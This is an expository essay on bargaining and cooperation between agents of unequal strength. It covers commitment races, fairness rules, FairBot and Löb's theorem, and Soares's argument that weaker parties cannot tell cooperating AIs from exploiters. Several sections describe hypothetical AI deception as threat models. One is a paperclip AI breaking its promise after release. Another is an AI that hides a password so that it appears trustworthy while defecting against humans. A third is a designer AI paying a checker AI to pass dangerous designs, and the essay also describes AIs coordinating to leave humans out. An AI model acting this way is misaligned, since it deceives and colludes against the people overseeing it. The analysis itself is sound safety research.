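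Agents without contact can have a race of this kind too. The outcome depends on whether an agent works out the other's demand before settling its own, regardless of clock time. If A settles on nine of the ten units without considering B, and B then works out what A has done, B can take one unit or none. A better modeller is more likely to end up in B's position because it is more likely to know the other's demand. Yudkowsky regards it as a warning sign when this reasoning implies that the agent with less computing power wins.

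Two capable agents can lose everything this way. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will wait and accept whatever is left, and a 40 percent chance that B has already settled on demanding half. Demanding half is worth 5 units to A, and demanding nine is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. If B has the same beliefs about A, both demand nine and get nothing. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a strategy can be optimal given an agent's beliefs and still leave everyone worse off. Both agents here calculated correctly from wrong beliefs about each other, and each had a reason not to find out more before deciding.

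Agents that only want to be treated fairly can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards it as bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have gained. When they meet, they fight an all-out war. The two solutions agree on every row of the table above, but they differ if both fallbacks are 0 and B has no use for more than four units. The Nash division is then 6/4, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky division gives A about 7.14 units and B about 2.86, which is 71 percent of the most each could have gained. If A insists on 7.14 and B insists on 4, there are not enough units for both.

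Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may not avoid this problem, because the pressure to commit early makes them commit while they still know little, and what they learn later comes too late to help. He says he holds these claims weakly and isn't certain the problem is a big one. It is also less destructive between separated partners, because they can't fight. If they commit to incompatible terms, each is left with what it can make of its own region, unless one has committed to fill its region with things the other hates.

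### Agreeing on what is fair

Yudkowsky has proposed ways to resist unfair demands without rejecting every deal that looks slightly unfair. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains one for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. A responder who thinks 5/5 is fair should accept a 6/4 division with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, and so does better by offering an even split. If the proposer asks for 9, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 5/9. This removes the incentive to ask for more than half, but if the proposer sincerely thinks 6/4 is fair, both players still get nothing about one time in six.

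In an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky considers two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 8 if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate. The second program might offer to cooperate in only three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first 9 and the second 14. Both would do better than under mutual defection, but a program that accepted could expect only offers like this in future.

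Now suppose the second program honestly believes that a fair split is 11 for the first program and 13 for itself, while the first believes it is 12 each. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one. The first program therefore refuses 11 and 13 but can accept 10 and 11, because the second program then gets less than 12. The second can also accept this, since both get less than it thinks fair. Together they keep five of the eight units they could have gained over mutual defection, and neither has benefited from its idea of fairness.

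In a comment on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. The first program would then get 11 and the second 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. Another reader objected that under this rule an agent loses nothing by reducing the other's share, and could do this out of spite or as a threat. Under Yudkowsky's version, an agent that claims more for itself also gets less.

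All of these rules must start from an idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's post assumes a "magical" one, because there is no natural scale on which to compare two agents' payoffs. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal treatment, gives each player its own set of outcomes it regards as fair.

DiGiovanni doubts that capable agents will all converge on such rules. When two agents both want mutual cooperation, better methods can remove the obstacle to it, but in a bargaining problem the obstacle is the other agent's demands. An agent's best way to bargain depends on whom it expects to meet, so equally capable agents with different histories may bargain differently. An agent confident that the other will back down may also refuse to join a procedure for resolving differences, since joining would encourage the other to ask for more. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict,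 and objects mainly to treating this as certain.

People who have worked on the problem still consider it open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) appeared in April 2025 and argued that an agent could escape another agent's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days the post carried a note about a potentially fatal flaw. Its author now claims only that the proposal might stop a small clash between demands from becoming a disaster.

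An agent that avoids simulating its partner also makes its own choice depend less on the partner's. DiGiovanni argues that agents in a commitment race have an incentive to do this, even if they are sophisticated enough to avoid careless commitments. Skill at bargaining may therefore lead an agent to reduce the responsiveness that would make cooperating with it worthwhile.

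## The argument that the weaker side cannot tell a cooperator from an exploiter

Yudkowsky expected two superintelligences to cooperate partly because they would know each other well. A much weaker agent may hardly understand its partner, and Yudkowsky expects strong agents to leave it out of their cooperation. Nate Soares, his coauthor on *Functional Decision Theory*, made this argument in detail in 2022, with Yudkowsky's help. Soares's main example is a group of people bargaining with a much smarter AI, but the argument applies whenever one side can't work out how the other makes decisions.

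### A bargain the weaker side cannot check

Soares was arguing against the idea that agents who follow a logical decision theory are friendly to one another, and that a superintelligence might therefore leave humanity a few stars. He said that an agent who follows such a theory cooperates only if doing so gets it more of what it wants. If someone puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, regardless of what the agent will do, the agent takes both if it can. In Newcomb's problem it would leave the $1,000, but here the contents don't depend on its choice. It also defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, because what is written on the rock doesn't depend on its choice either.

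The agent might cooperate with the rock if others would punish it for defecting. Suppose a fraction *r* of its partners are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock. With the payoffs used so far, an agent that cooperates with rocks always gets 2. An agent that exploits them gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everyone else, or 1 + 2*r* on average, so exploiting is better if more than half of its partners are rocks. Partners with more to offer would count for more, and Soares doubts that enough of them would punish the defection.

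In Soares's main example, people have locked up an AI that wants only paperclips. They consider releasing it if it promises to leave them half the universe. Soares expects a real AI would manipulate them into letting it out, but sets that aside. The people study the AI, can't fully understand it, and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50 percent. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than they expect from the next AI someone builds, so they release it.

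Soares thinks people who release an AI in return for its promise will get nothing. By the same reasoning, they would release every AI that looks like this one, including all those that will break the promise. Keeping the promise doesn't make the AI any more likely to get out, and breaking it yields twice as many paperclips. The AI has a reason to keep its promise only if these people would have kept it locked up had it been going to cheat. Their decision about this AI has to depend on what it will do, so being better than chance at picking out trustworthy AIs in general isn't enough.

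An AI that would keep the promise has a reason to make its mind easy to understand. But any AI has an even stronger reason to look trustworthy and then cheat. Soares imagines one that hides a password in a part of its mind that people can't understand. It cooperates with any superintelligence that can read the password and defects against everyone else. People who understood most of its mind might take it for a sound cooperator, even though it would defect against them.

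### When a partner can choose its type

Soares's conclusion seems to conflict with the earlier result that an agent should cooperate if her partner is at least as likely to be a conditional cooperator as an unconditional defector. That result is correct if the partner's type doesn't depend on how she decides. But Soares is worried about partners that know how she decides and adapt to it.

This example, which is not from Soares, shows the difference. The agent tests each partner and cooperates if the partner passes. A conditional cooperator passes with probability *a* and an unconditional defector with probability *b*. The partner knows both numbers and chooses which type to be.

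- A conditional cooperator gets 2 if it passes and 1 if it fails, so it expects 2*a* + (1 − *a*) = 1 + *a*.
- An unconditional defector gets 3 if it passes and 1 if it fails, so it expects 3*b* + (1 − *b*) = 1 + 2*b*.

Being a conditional cooperator is better only if the test is more than twice as likely to pass a cooperator as a defector (*a* > 2*b*).

| How the agent decides | *a* | *b* | A cooperator expects | A defector expects |
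|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts everyone** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| **Uses a poor test** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| **Uses a better test** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Only the better test gives the partner a reason to cooperate. The threshold is the same in Soares's example, where an honest AI gets half the universe with probability *a* and a dishonest one gets all of it with probability *b*.

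An outcome-level prediction can be the same for a cooperator and a defector. If the agent's test uses only this prediction, it passes both equally often (*a* equals *b*), so the partner does better by defecting whenever the test passes anyone. If the agent trusts everyone because she thinks half of all partners are conditional cooperators, every partner that can choose will defect and her estimate will be wrong.

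The better test works only if the agent turns away some partners that she believes would have cooperated. Under this test, every partner that can choose becomes a conditional cooperator, so she knows that even the ones that fail are honest, and she would get 2 instead of 1 by cooperating with them. But if she started accepting partners that fail, she would also accept defectors, and partners would have no reason to stay honest.

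Some partners may be unable to adapt to the agent. Suppose 80 percent of those are conditional cooperators, and the agent trusts everyone, so partners who adapt to her exploit her. If 30 percent of all partners adapt, her chance of meeting a conditional cooperator is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and she should still cooperate. If 40 percent adapt, the chance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and she should defect. So Soares's conclusion depends on how many partners adapt. To adapt, a partner has to know roughly how she decides, and a much stronger partner can probably work that out.

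### Used cars and childhood promises

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such a partner to a used car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should buy only if the car has at least an 80 percent chance of working. If the chance is lower, honest salesmen lose sales because of the dishonest ones.

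The problem is worse if the salesmen can tell who knows about cars. A salesman might then be honest with mechanics and sell broken cars to everyone else. His excellent reputation among mechanics would mislead other buyers. Observers usually judge competence by track record, but a record of honest dealing with strong partners may not predict honest dealing with weak ones.

In one version of the negotiation, people could still shut down a young AI, and a reckless developer is two months from building another AI that would destroy them both. Both sides would be better off with a deal, but even if the AI could bind itself, people couldn't tell whether it had done so or was lying. It might offer them tools for reading its mind, but they couldn't check those either. It might also be sincere but wrong about what it will want once it is far more capable, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises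 they made when they were four.

People sometimes keep promises when they have nothing more to gain. According to *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, natural selection could not easily produce people who kept promises only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating. Partners with this distaste don't adapt to each agent they meet, so an agent who was reasonably confident of meeting one could cooperate without a good test for telling cooperators from exploiters. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training an AI would produce the same distaste.

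They also doubt that human honor is reliable when one side is much stronger. Some European powers mostly kept their treaties with Native American tribes, but others broke them once the tribes could no longer resist. This is weak evidence about AI, but it suggests that even partners with a sense of honor may treat the weak differently from their equals.

An agent in a separate region is protected from some of this. Her partner can't send her anything, so it can't give her misleading tools or talk her into a bad deal. But she can't examine her partner's code, and the people Soares describes can't tell what the AI will do even though they have its code.

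### Cooperation that leaves the weak out

Strong agents may be able to pass each other's tests. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, imagines a world with humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the superintelligences would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humans, because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also doubts that people could keep such agents in check by setting them against each other.

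He gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to make staples. People have a second AI check the designs, and this one secretly wants to make paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants, because it can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through, as long as the checker can verify the commitment. If people did the checking themselves, the designer would have no reason to make them the same offer, because they couldn't verify it.

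A reader of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares the situation to that of a developing country's leader who tries to play two rival industrial nations against each other. The rivals understand each other much better than the leader understands either, so they see through the scheme and use it to their own advantage.

One of Soares's readers described how a strong agent could undercut the weaker side even if the weaker side could verify promises. Suppose people refuse to release an AI that wants paperclips unless it leaves them half the universe. The AI expects that if it stays locked up, another laboratory will soon release an AI that wants staples. The first AI can offer to stay locked up, or to defect in some other way that lets the second AI come into existence, in exchange for the second AI filling three-quarters of the universe with paperclips and a quarter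 with staples. Both AIs do better than if the first had accepted the people's terms, and the people get nothing.

Yudkowsky treats it as obvious that humans can't join agreements among superintelligences, and doesn't derive it. One reader thought his statement would not persuade anyone who didn't already agree. The statement also assumes that the twenty agents understand each other's decisions well enough to make verifiable commitments, and that they can settle on terms. Both can be hard even for very capable agents. But if they fail, humans still don't gain a partner whose commitments they can verify. The claim that humans can't join such agreements is therefore better supported than the claim that all the superintelligences will.

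### The side that moves first

The stronger agent can often predict exactly what the weaker one will do, while the weaker has only a rough idea of what the stronger will do. In effect, the weaker agent moves first and the stronger responds. The weaker agent may intend to cooperate only if her partner will. But if a cooperator and a defector would look the same to her, she will make the same choice with either, and her partner can predict it. If that choice is to cooperate, a partner that cares only about its payoff will defect.

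Moving first is an advantage in some games, as in a commitment race. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two players who each demand a whole number of dollars from 0 to 3 and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 3. A player who knows the other predicts her perfectly can demand 2, and the predictor then does best by taking 1. Committing first doesn't help in this way in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. The best response to a defector is to defect, so a weaker agent who defects first gets a payoff of only 1.

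*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Gary Drescher that also seems to favor the weaker side. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent and has only a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and of the agent's computing power.

The agent runs the simulation and learns whether the predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box. It then treats the contents as settled and also takes the $1,000. The predictor doesn't need a simulation to know that such an agent will do this, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent without enough computing power to run the simulation might have left the $1,000 and received the million.

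Here a weak predictor is right about a much stronger agent without tracing its reasoning. But the predictor has to know how the agent treats a prediction the agent has already worked out, so this is not an outcome-level prediction based on the agent's competence. Some critics think a sensible agent would not fall into the trap. They argue that running a program that contains an accurate description of you doesn't make your decision for you, so the agent should still leave the $1,000. If they are right, the strong agent can win the million by choosing as if it had never run the simulation.

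### Logical time

Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski describe such cases using logical time, which orders facts by how they depend on each other rather than by when they happen. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that the move would lose, and plays something else. The imagined game never took place on the board, but it comes before the real move in logical time because the real move depends on it. Demski treats logical time as an informal aid to thinking and didn't want anyone to define it formally.

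Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be later in logical time. Being later is not always an advantage, because in the game of Chicken the driver who commits first does better. In a trade between unequal partners, the stronger side will normally be later, since it can work out the weaker side's decision before making its own.

An agent that is earlier in logical time can still predict a later one, but it loses some accuracy. Demski illustrates this with a hitchhiker stranded in the desert, who can get a lift only by convincing a driver that he will pay when they reach town. The driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces. Ekman has seen many faces and knows how people with such faces tend to behave, so he can predict what the hitchhiker will do without simulating his mind.

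Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical claims and improve them over time. According to Demski, if agents with far more computing power settle into a reliable pattern in some kind of situation, an inductor with much less can learn to forecast their decisions accurately. This is the best reason to think a weak agent could sometimes predict whether a strong one will cooperate. But the weak agent would need to have learned from similar agents in similar situations. If it is cut off from its partner, it can do this only if some agents in its own region are like the partner. An agent such as Soares's AI, with its hidden password, might also deliberately resemble a trustworthy one.

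Demski also suggests that agents can treat a single game as if it were repeated, because they can compare it with similar games, including the same game played by agents who have thought about it for less time. They could then use strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. But repeated games can have almost any outcome, including constant defection. A weaker agent can also use this method only if it can work out what the stronger one did in those earlier games.

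### Smart players who lose

One commenter thought Soares's argument conflicted with what Yudkowsky had said in an older discussion. The commenter had described a population whose members meet repeatedly in pairs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other loses 10. A random half of the results become public. A player who cheats someone of good reputation gains 1 immediately but has a 50 percent chance of losing 2 in every later round, so everyone has reason to cooperate.

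Now suppose some smart players can predict which results will stay private, and everyone knows who they are. If they cheat only in private rounds, a partner who always cooperates with them gets 2 half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average of −4. Other players therefore refuse to cooperate with the smart players, whose ability to predict leaves them with 0 per round instead of 2.

Yudkowsky replied that smart players would foresee this and cooperate in private rounds too, and that others would predict their cooperation and could trust them. The commenter objected that the others can't simulate the smart players, so their trust doesn't depend on what the smart players actually decide. The commenter concluded that the smart players have no reason to cooperate in private, and that the others are right to distrust them.

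Soares makes much the same objection to trusting an AI. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky's earlier view implied that people should be able to cooperate with a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that by weaker players he had meant ones who couldn't predict which rounds would be private but could otherwise simulate the smart players faithfully, and that he had not been thinking of humans. Read this way, his two views are compatible, because a weaker agent can take part if it can predict whether its partner will cooperate, which humans are bad at. But the commenter pointed to remarks in the old discussion that did seem to be about humans, so it's less clear that Yudkowsky held this view all along.

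### Would a small share be different?

Another critic accepts Soares's argument when the share at stake is half the universe, but not when it is between a millionth and a trillionth. A strong agent would lose very little by giving that much away, so even a slight chance of benefiting from cooperation might be enough to justify it.

The earlier test can be adapted to this case. Suppose an honest AI gives away a fraction *f* of the universe and a dishonest one keeps everything. Honesty is better for the AI if *a*(1 − *f*) is greater than *b*, or equivalently if

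*a*/*b* > 1/(1 − *f*).

For half the universe, the test must again be more than twice as likely to pass an honest AI as a dishonest one. For a millionth, it need only be about 1.000001 times as likely, so people would hardly need to do better than chance.

Soares considered a share as small as one star system, which he puts at 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. He thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough that people's decision didn't depend on its honesty to keep even that share for itself. It would need about 80 bits of evidence, since 2⁸⁰ is about 10²⁴. If people had managed to tell honest AIs from dishonest ones, there would be traces of how they did it. If the AI looked back and saw that they had never examined the right part of its mind, it would know that their decision could not have depended on what they would have found there.

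This reply works only if the AI decides after looking back. An AI that settled its policy earlier, without knowing how well the people would test it, would have to give some weight to the possibility that they'd succeed. One of Soares's readers also thought agents may reasonably differ in how readily they see their decisions as linked to those of other agents. One agent might see a link with anything that reasons roughly as it does, while another might see one only with near-perfect copies. Even if such links exist, they might not help humans, who would not know which of their actions would lead the AI to treat them well.

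The critic who defended the tiny share didn't think it would keep people safe. An AI that meant to leave them something might still kill hundreds of millions while taking control.

### Asking someone else to pay

If people can't make a deal with the AI, perhaps a stronger agent could make one for them. In 2024 Soares and several others debated whether distant parties might persuade a hostile AI to spare humanity by offering to use some of their own resources for whatever the AI wanted. These parties could be aliens, or human descendants in other branches of the quantum multiverse where people had built a friendly superintelligence.

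Soares had earlier seen little to gain from such a trade. Human survivors who fill half a universe with paperclips, so that an AI elsewhere will devote half of its universe to human lives, could have used their own half for human lives instead. But the trade makes sense if the first resources matter much more than later ones. One commenter said she would rather have a certain future with 100 million people, including herself and those she loved, than a 1 percent chance of anything at all and a 99 percent chance of extinction. A surviving civilization that felt this way might give up a little of its universe as insurance against the cases in which it didn't survive.

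Suppose civilizations that survive would each spend a millionth of their resources on this, and only one in a thousand survives. That leaves a billionth of a universe to spend for each civilization. If the AI demands a thousand times what it gives up, humanity still gets a trillionth of its own universe. Soares doubted the premises. He thought civilizations like ours might mostly fail together, leaving few survivors to contribute. He also argued that the AI would compare this offer with others, and that well-meaning aliens might buy something people didn't want. He expected other things to matter more, such as aliens buying stored records of human minds from the AI.

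Another version relies on simulations. Suppose one AI is real, distant aliens are simulating a second, and neither AI can tell which it is. Each learns that if it gives up a planet, it will receive ten real planets if it is simulated but just lose the planet if it is real. An AI that thinks it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being simulated expects to gain by giving up the planet, so a real AI that thinks this will give one up too.

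Soares objected that the simulators would not know which AIs had really come into existence. They could easily invent plausible AIs, but finding the real ones would be much harder, just as it is easier to draw a plausible arrangement of a gas's molecules than one that could have come from the gas's actual past. Each bit of information the simulators lack halves their chance of simulating the right AI. With 20 bits missing, the chance is about one in a million, and the AI should be correspondingly confident that it's real.

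His opponent replied that the AI is just as ignorant. It doesn't know which AIs physics actually produces, so everything it notices about its world is equally surprising whether that world is real or simulated. If half of all civilizations build a friendly AI, the other half build a hostile one, and each friendly AI runs two simulations of a hostile one, there are two simulated hostile AIs for every real one. A hostile AI that knows only this should think there's a two-thirds chance that it's in a simulation. Soares answered that a real world has a simpler explanation than a simulated one, because explaining a simulated world means specifying both the simulation and the universe that contains it. They didn't agree, and his opponent proposed a $100 bet on what a panel of judges would decide.

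One participant put the chance that some insurance trade would save a substantial part of humanity at about 30 percent, if nothing that took fewer resources had already done so. He also pointed out that people today couldn't make the trade themselves, because they can't make their decisions depend on those of distant aliens and can't rescue anyone. The trader would be the friendly superintelligence that humanity might have built, which never existed in a world that a hostile AI has taken over. Distant partners would have to predict what it would have given them in return, and be willing to trade on that basis.

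## Proving one fact about the partner

The weaker agent needs to know whether the partner will cooperate if she does. She can't predict all of the partner's actions, and she can't infer this one from a prediction that the partner will get what it wants. She might instead prove this one fact without predicting the rest of the partner's behavior. Barasz and colleagues worked out how programs that can read each other's code could do this.

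### FairBot

One of their programs, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also express facts about programs, because we can encode any program as a number. As long as the axioms prove only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent will too.

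Earlier work relied on a cruder program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them, or if one is in C++ and the other in Python. FairBot doesn't have this weakness, because it needs a proof about what the opponent does, however the opponent's code is written.

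FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, which is much less obvious. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had. Each program seems to need the other to cooperate first, so one would expect both to search until they give up and then defect.

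### Löb's theorem

Let □x mean "there is a proof of x". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the axioms prove □x → x (if there is a proof of x, then x is true), they also prove x.

This is surprising, because □x → x looks harmless whatever x is. Critch's example is the claim that if the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture, has a proof, then it is true. If the axioms could prove this claim, they could prove the hypothesis itself, so they would prove something false if the hypothesis were false.

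The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. A method that goes back to Kurt Gödel lets us construct ψ so that it is provably equivalent to □ψ → x. Suppose the axioms prove □x → x.

1. If ψ has a proof, so does □ψ → x, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, so does □ψ, because the axioms are strong enough to check the proof.
3. Putting these together, if ψ has a proof, so does x. In symbols, □ψ → □x.
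4. Since □x → x, it follows that □ψ → x.
5. Step 4 is equivalent to ψ, so we have proved ψ.
6. Since ψ has a proof, □ψ holds, and x follows by step 4.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. We can see from the code that □B → A and □A → B.
2. So if A and B both have proofs, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each.
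4. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof.

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev. The only fact the argument uses about each program is what it does if it finds a proof. The argument doesn't follow either search step by step, so it avoids the endless nesting of two programs that simulate each other. The essay *Acausal normalcy* recommends proofs over simulations for this reason.

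Critch notes that a causal decision theorist would still want each program to defect, as with the twins. But a program that defected would have different code, and the other FairBot would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a simpler way to get the same kind of cooperation. His lemma has a different assumption. If the axioms prove □(□x → x) → x, then they prove x.

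1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because a proof of x gives a proof of whatever follows from x.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because we have just proved step 4.
6. x, from steps 5 and 3.

The proof does not need a self-referential sentence. It also does not require the axioms to prove that every provable statement is provably provable, which the second step of Löb's argument relied on.

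In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) explains the lemma by taking x to mean that everyone in a group cooperates. He reads □x → x as meaning that the group is trustworthy, since it cooperates if there is a proof that it will. If each member cooperates when it finds a proof that the group is trustworthy, the lemma's assumption holds and everyone cooperates. A defector can't exploit the group, just as it can't exploit FairBot, because by Löb's theorem a proof of □x → x guarantees a proof of x. The post *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* estimates that this approach is roughly three times as efficient as using Löb's theorem, judging by the length and complexity of the proofs.

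### Searches that have to stop

The FairBot that Barasz and colleagues analyzed can find proofs of any length, so no computer could run it. Critch's version searches only for proofs of up to *k* characters. Two such programs defect if *k* is too small for any proof to fit, but Critch showed that they cooperate once *k* is large enough.

To do this, he needed a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. Let x(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Suppose the axioms prove, for every *k*, that x(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters. Then the axioms prove x(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

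The limit *f*(*k*) has to grow fast enough for the argument to fit within it. Writing down *k* takes about log *k* digits. The argument also has to include a proof that another proof is valid, which may be longer than the proof it checks. Critch expected the increase in length to be roughly proportional in practice, in which case *f*(*k*) only has to grow faster than log *k*. For FairBot, *f*(*k*) is *k*, which grows far faster.

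In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They proved that the increase is no worse than a polynomial of degree 16, instead of assuming that it is proportional. That is enough for the theorem, but it leaves open how large *k* must be. The sixteenth power of the number of binary digits in *k* is greater than *k* until *k* reaches about 10³², so this bound can't show that a practical limit would be enough. The real threshold may be much lower, but nobody has calculated it. Searching every possible proof up to even a modest length is impractical anyway, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them.

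### Stronger axioms and longer searches

A stronger partner is not necessarily harder to prove things about. A partner that searches further than the weaker agent covers every proof she covers, and one with extra axioms can still use every proof from hers. So if the partner's rule is to cooperate if it finds a proof, its strength makes it more likely to find one, and she can rely on the rule without knowing what else the partner can prove.

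Critch's second theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* covers two programs with different limits, *m* and *n*. They cooperate as long as both limits are above some threshold, even if one is a billion times the other. The programs don't have to be FairBots, but each must cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Each must also search further when its opponent's code is longer. If the work of checking a proof is proportional to its length, an extra 7ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent with ℓ characters of code, which is seven million characters when ℓ is 1,000.

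Programs with different axioms can also cooperate. Barasz and colleagues require only that there is a set of axioms whose results both programs accept. Löb's theorem must hold for this set, and the set must be able to prove that both programs accept its results. For example, one FairBot might add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, and another the axiom that it is inconsistent. The two still cooperate, because their proof uses neither extra axiom.

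The weaker agent can't prove that her partner will cooperate if that cooperation depends on something her axioms can't prove. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, can't prove its own consistency. We can add its consistency as an axiom, then add the consistency of the resulting system, and so on, to get stronger systems. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called WaitFairBot, whose cooperation depends partly on one of these consistency claims being true. Mathematicians generally believe such claims, but an ordinary FairBot can't prove that WaitFairBot will cooperate, because that would also prove that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot therefore defects, and so does WaitFairBot. The same problem arises for any program in the class they study that defects against unconditional defectors, if the level of the consistency claim is high enough.

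### Proving that a search fails

FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, although it would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against an unconditional defector. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because its search for a proof of cooperation fails. To prove that the search fails, PrudentBot has to rule out that FairBot's axioms prove a falsehood, so it needs stronger axioms than FairBot's. If PrudentBot used the same axioms for both tests, two PrudentBots would not cooperate.

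A similar problem arises when searches have limits. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof, of at most *k* characters, that it will itself defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If it found one, it would cooperate, and the axioms would imply something false, so the search must fail and the program defects. No proof that it defects can be *k* characters or shorter, because the search would have found it. Proving that a search fails can therefore require a longer proof than the search allows.

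If a version of PrudentBot uses the same proof-length limit for both of its tests, nobody knows whether it cooperates with a FairBot, or even with a copy of itself, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

This matters when the partners are unequal, because an agent with a short search is unlikely to be able to prove that a much longer search will find nothing. The agent may be able to prove that its partner will cooperate if that cooperation depends on the partner finding a proof, but it may be unable to do so if the cooperation depends on the partner not finding something, even when the partner will cooperate.

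### Small changes in the code

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will defect. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. It is FairBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. The table gives the results when the search limits are equal and large enough. Each entry lists the row program's move first.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | CupodBot |
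|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate | defect, cooperate |
| **CupodBot** | cooperate, cooperate | defect, defect | cooperate, defect | defect, defect |

Although CupodBot cooperates by default, two CupodBots defect against each other. The argument that two FairBots cooperate also works with the moves swapped, so each CupodBot finds a proof that the other will defect.

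In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) showed that some programs cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and vice versa. They listed the match between FairBot and CupodBot as one of ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues solved it by symmetry. Swapping the two moves turns any proof about one program into an equally long proof about the other, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

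Even experts can misjudge very short programs. One of the programs from 2022 defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch and colleagues said, as an example, that it cooperates with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everyone. If the program found a proof of that statement, it would defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole statement would be true. Since a proof would make the statement true, Löb's theorem implies that there is one.

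### Trusting a successor

An agent that designs its own successor also has to reason about something stronger than itself. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* compares this with the position of Deep Blue's programmers. They couldn't foresee its moves, but they were justified in believing that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively, because they knew how it searched through possible continuations.

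Suppose an agent wants a smarter successor to design a bridge. It can't predict the design, but it can try to prove the following:

For every design *d*, if the successor chooses *d*, the bridge will stand.

The statement refers to the successor's choices only through the quantifier "for every design," so the agent never has to say which design the successor will choose. If the agent can prove the statement, it has a prediction about the outcome, expressed in logic.

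The obvious way to prove this fact is to build a successor that only chooses designs it has proved safe. The agent then needs to know that any design the successor proves safe is safe, which is □x → x again. If the successor uses the same axioms as the agent, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only for designs it could already prove safe without a successor. If the agent instead adopted □x → x as an axiom about its own proofs for every statement x, including "0 = 1", Löb's theorem would give a proof that 0 = 1.

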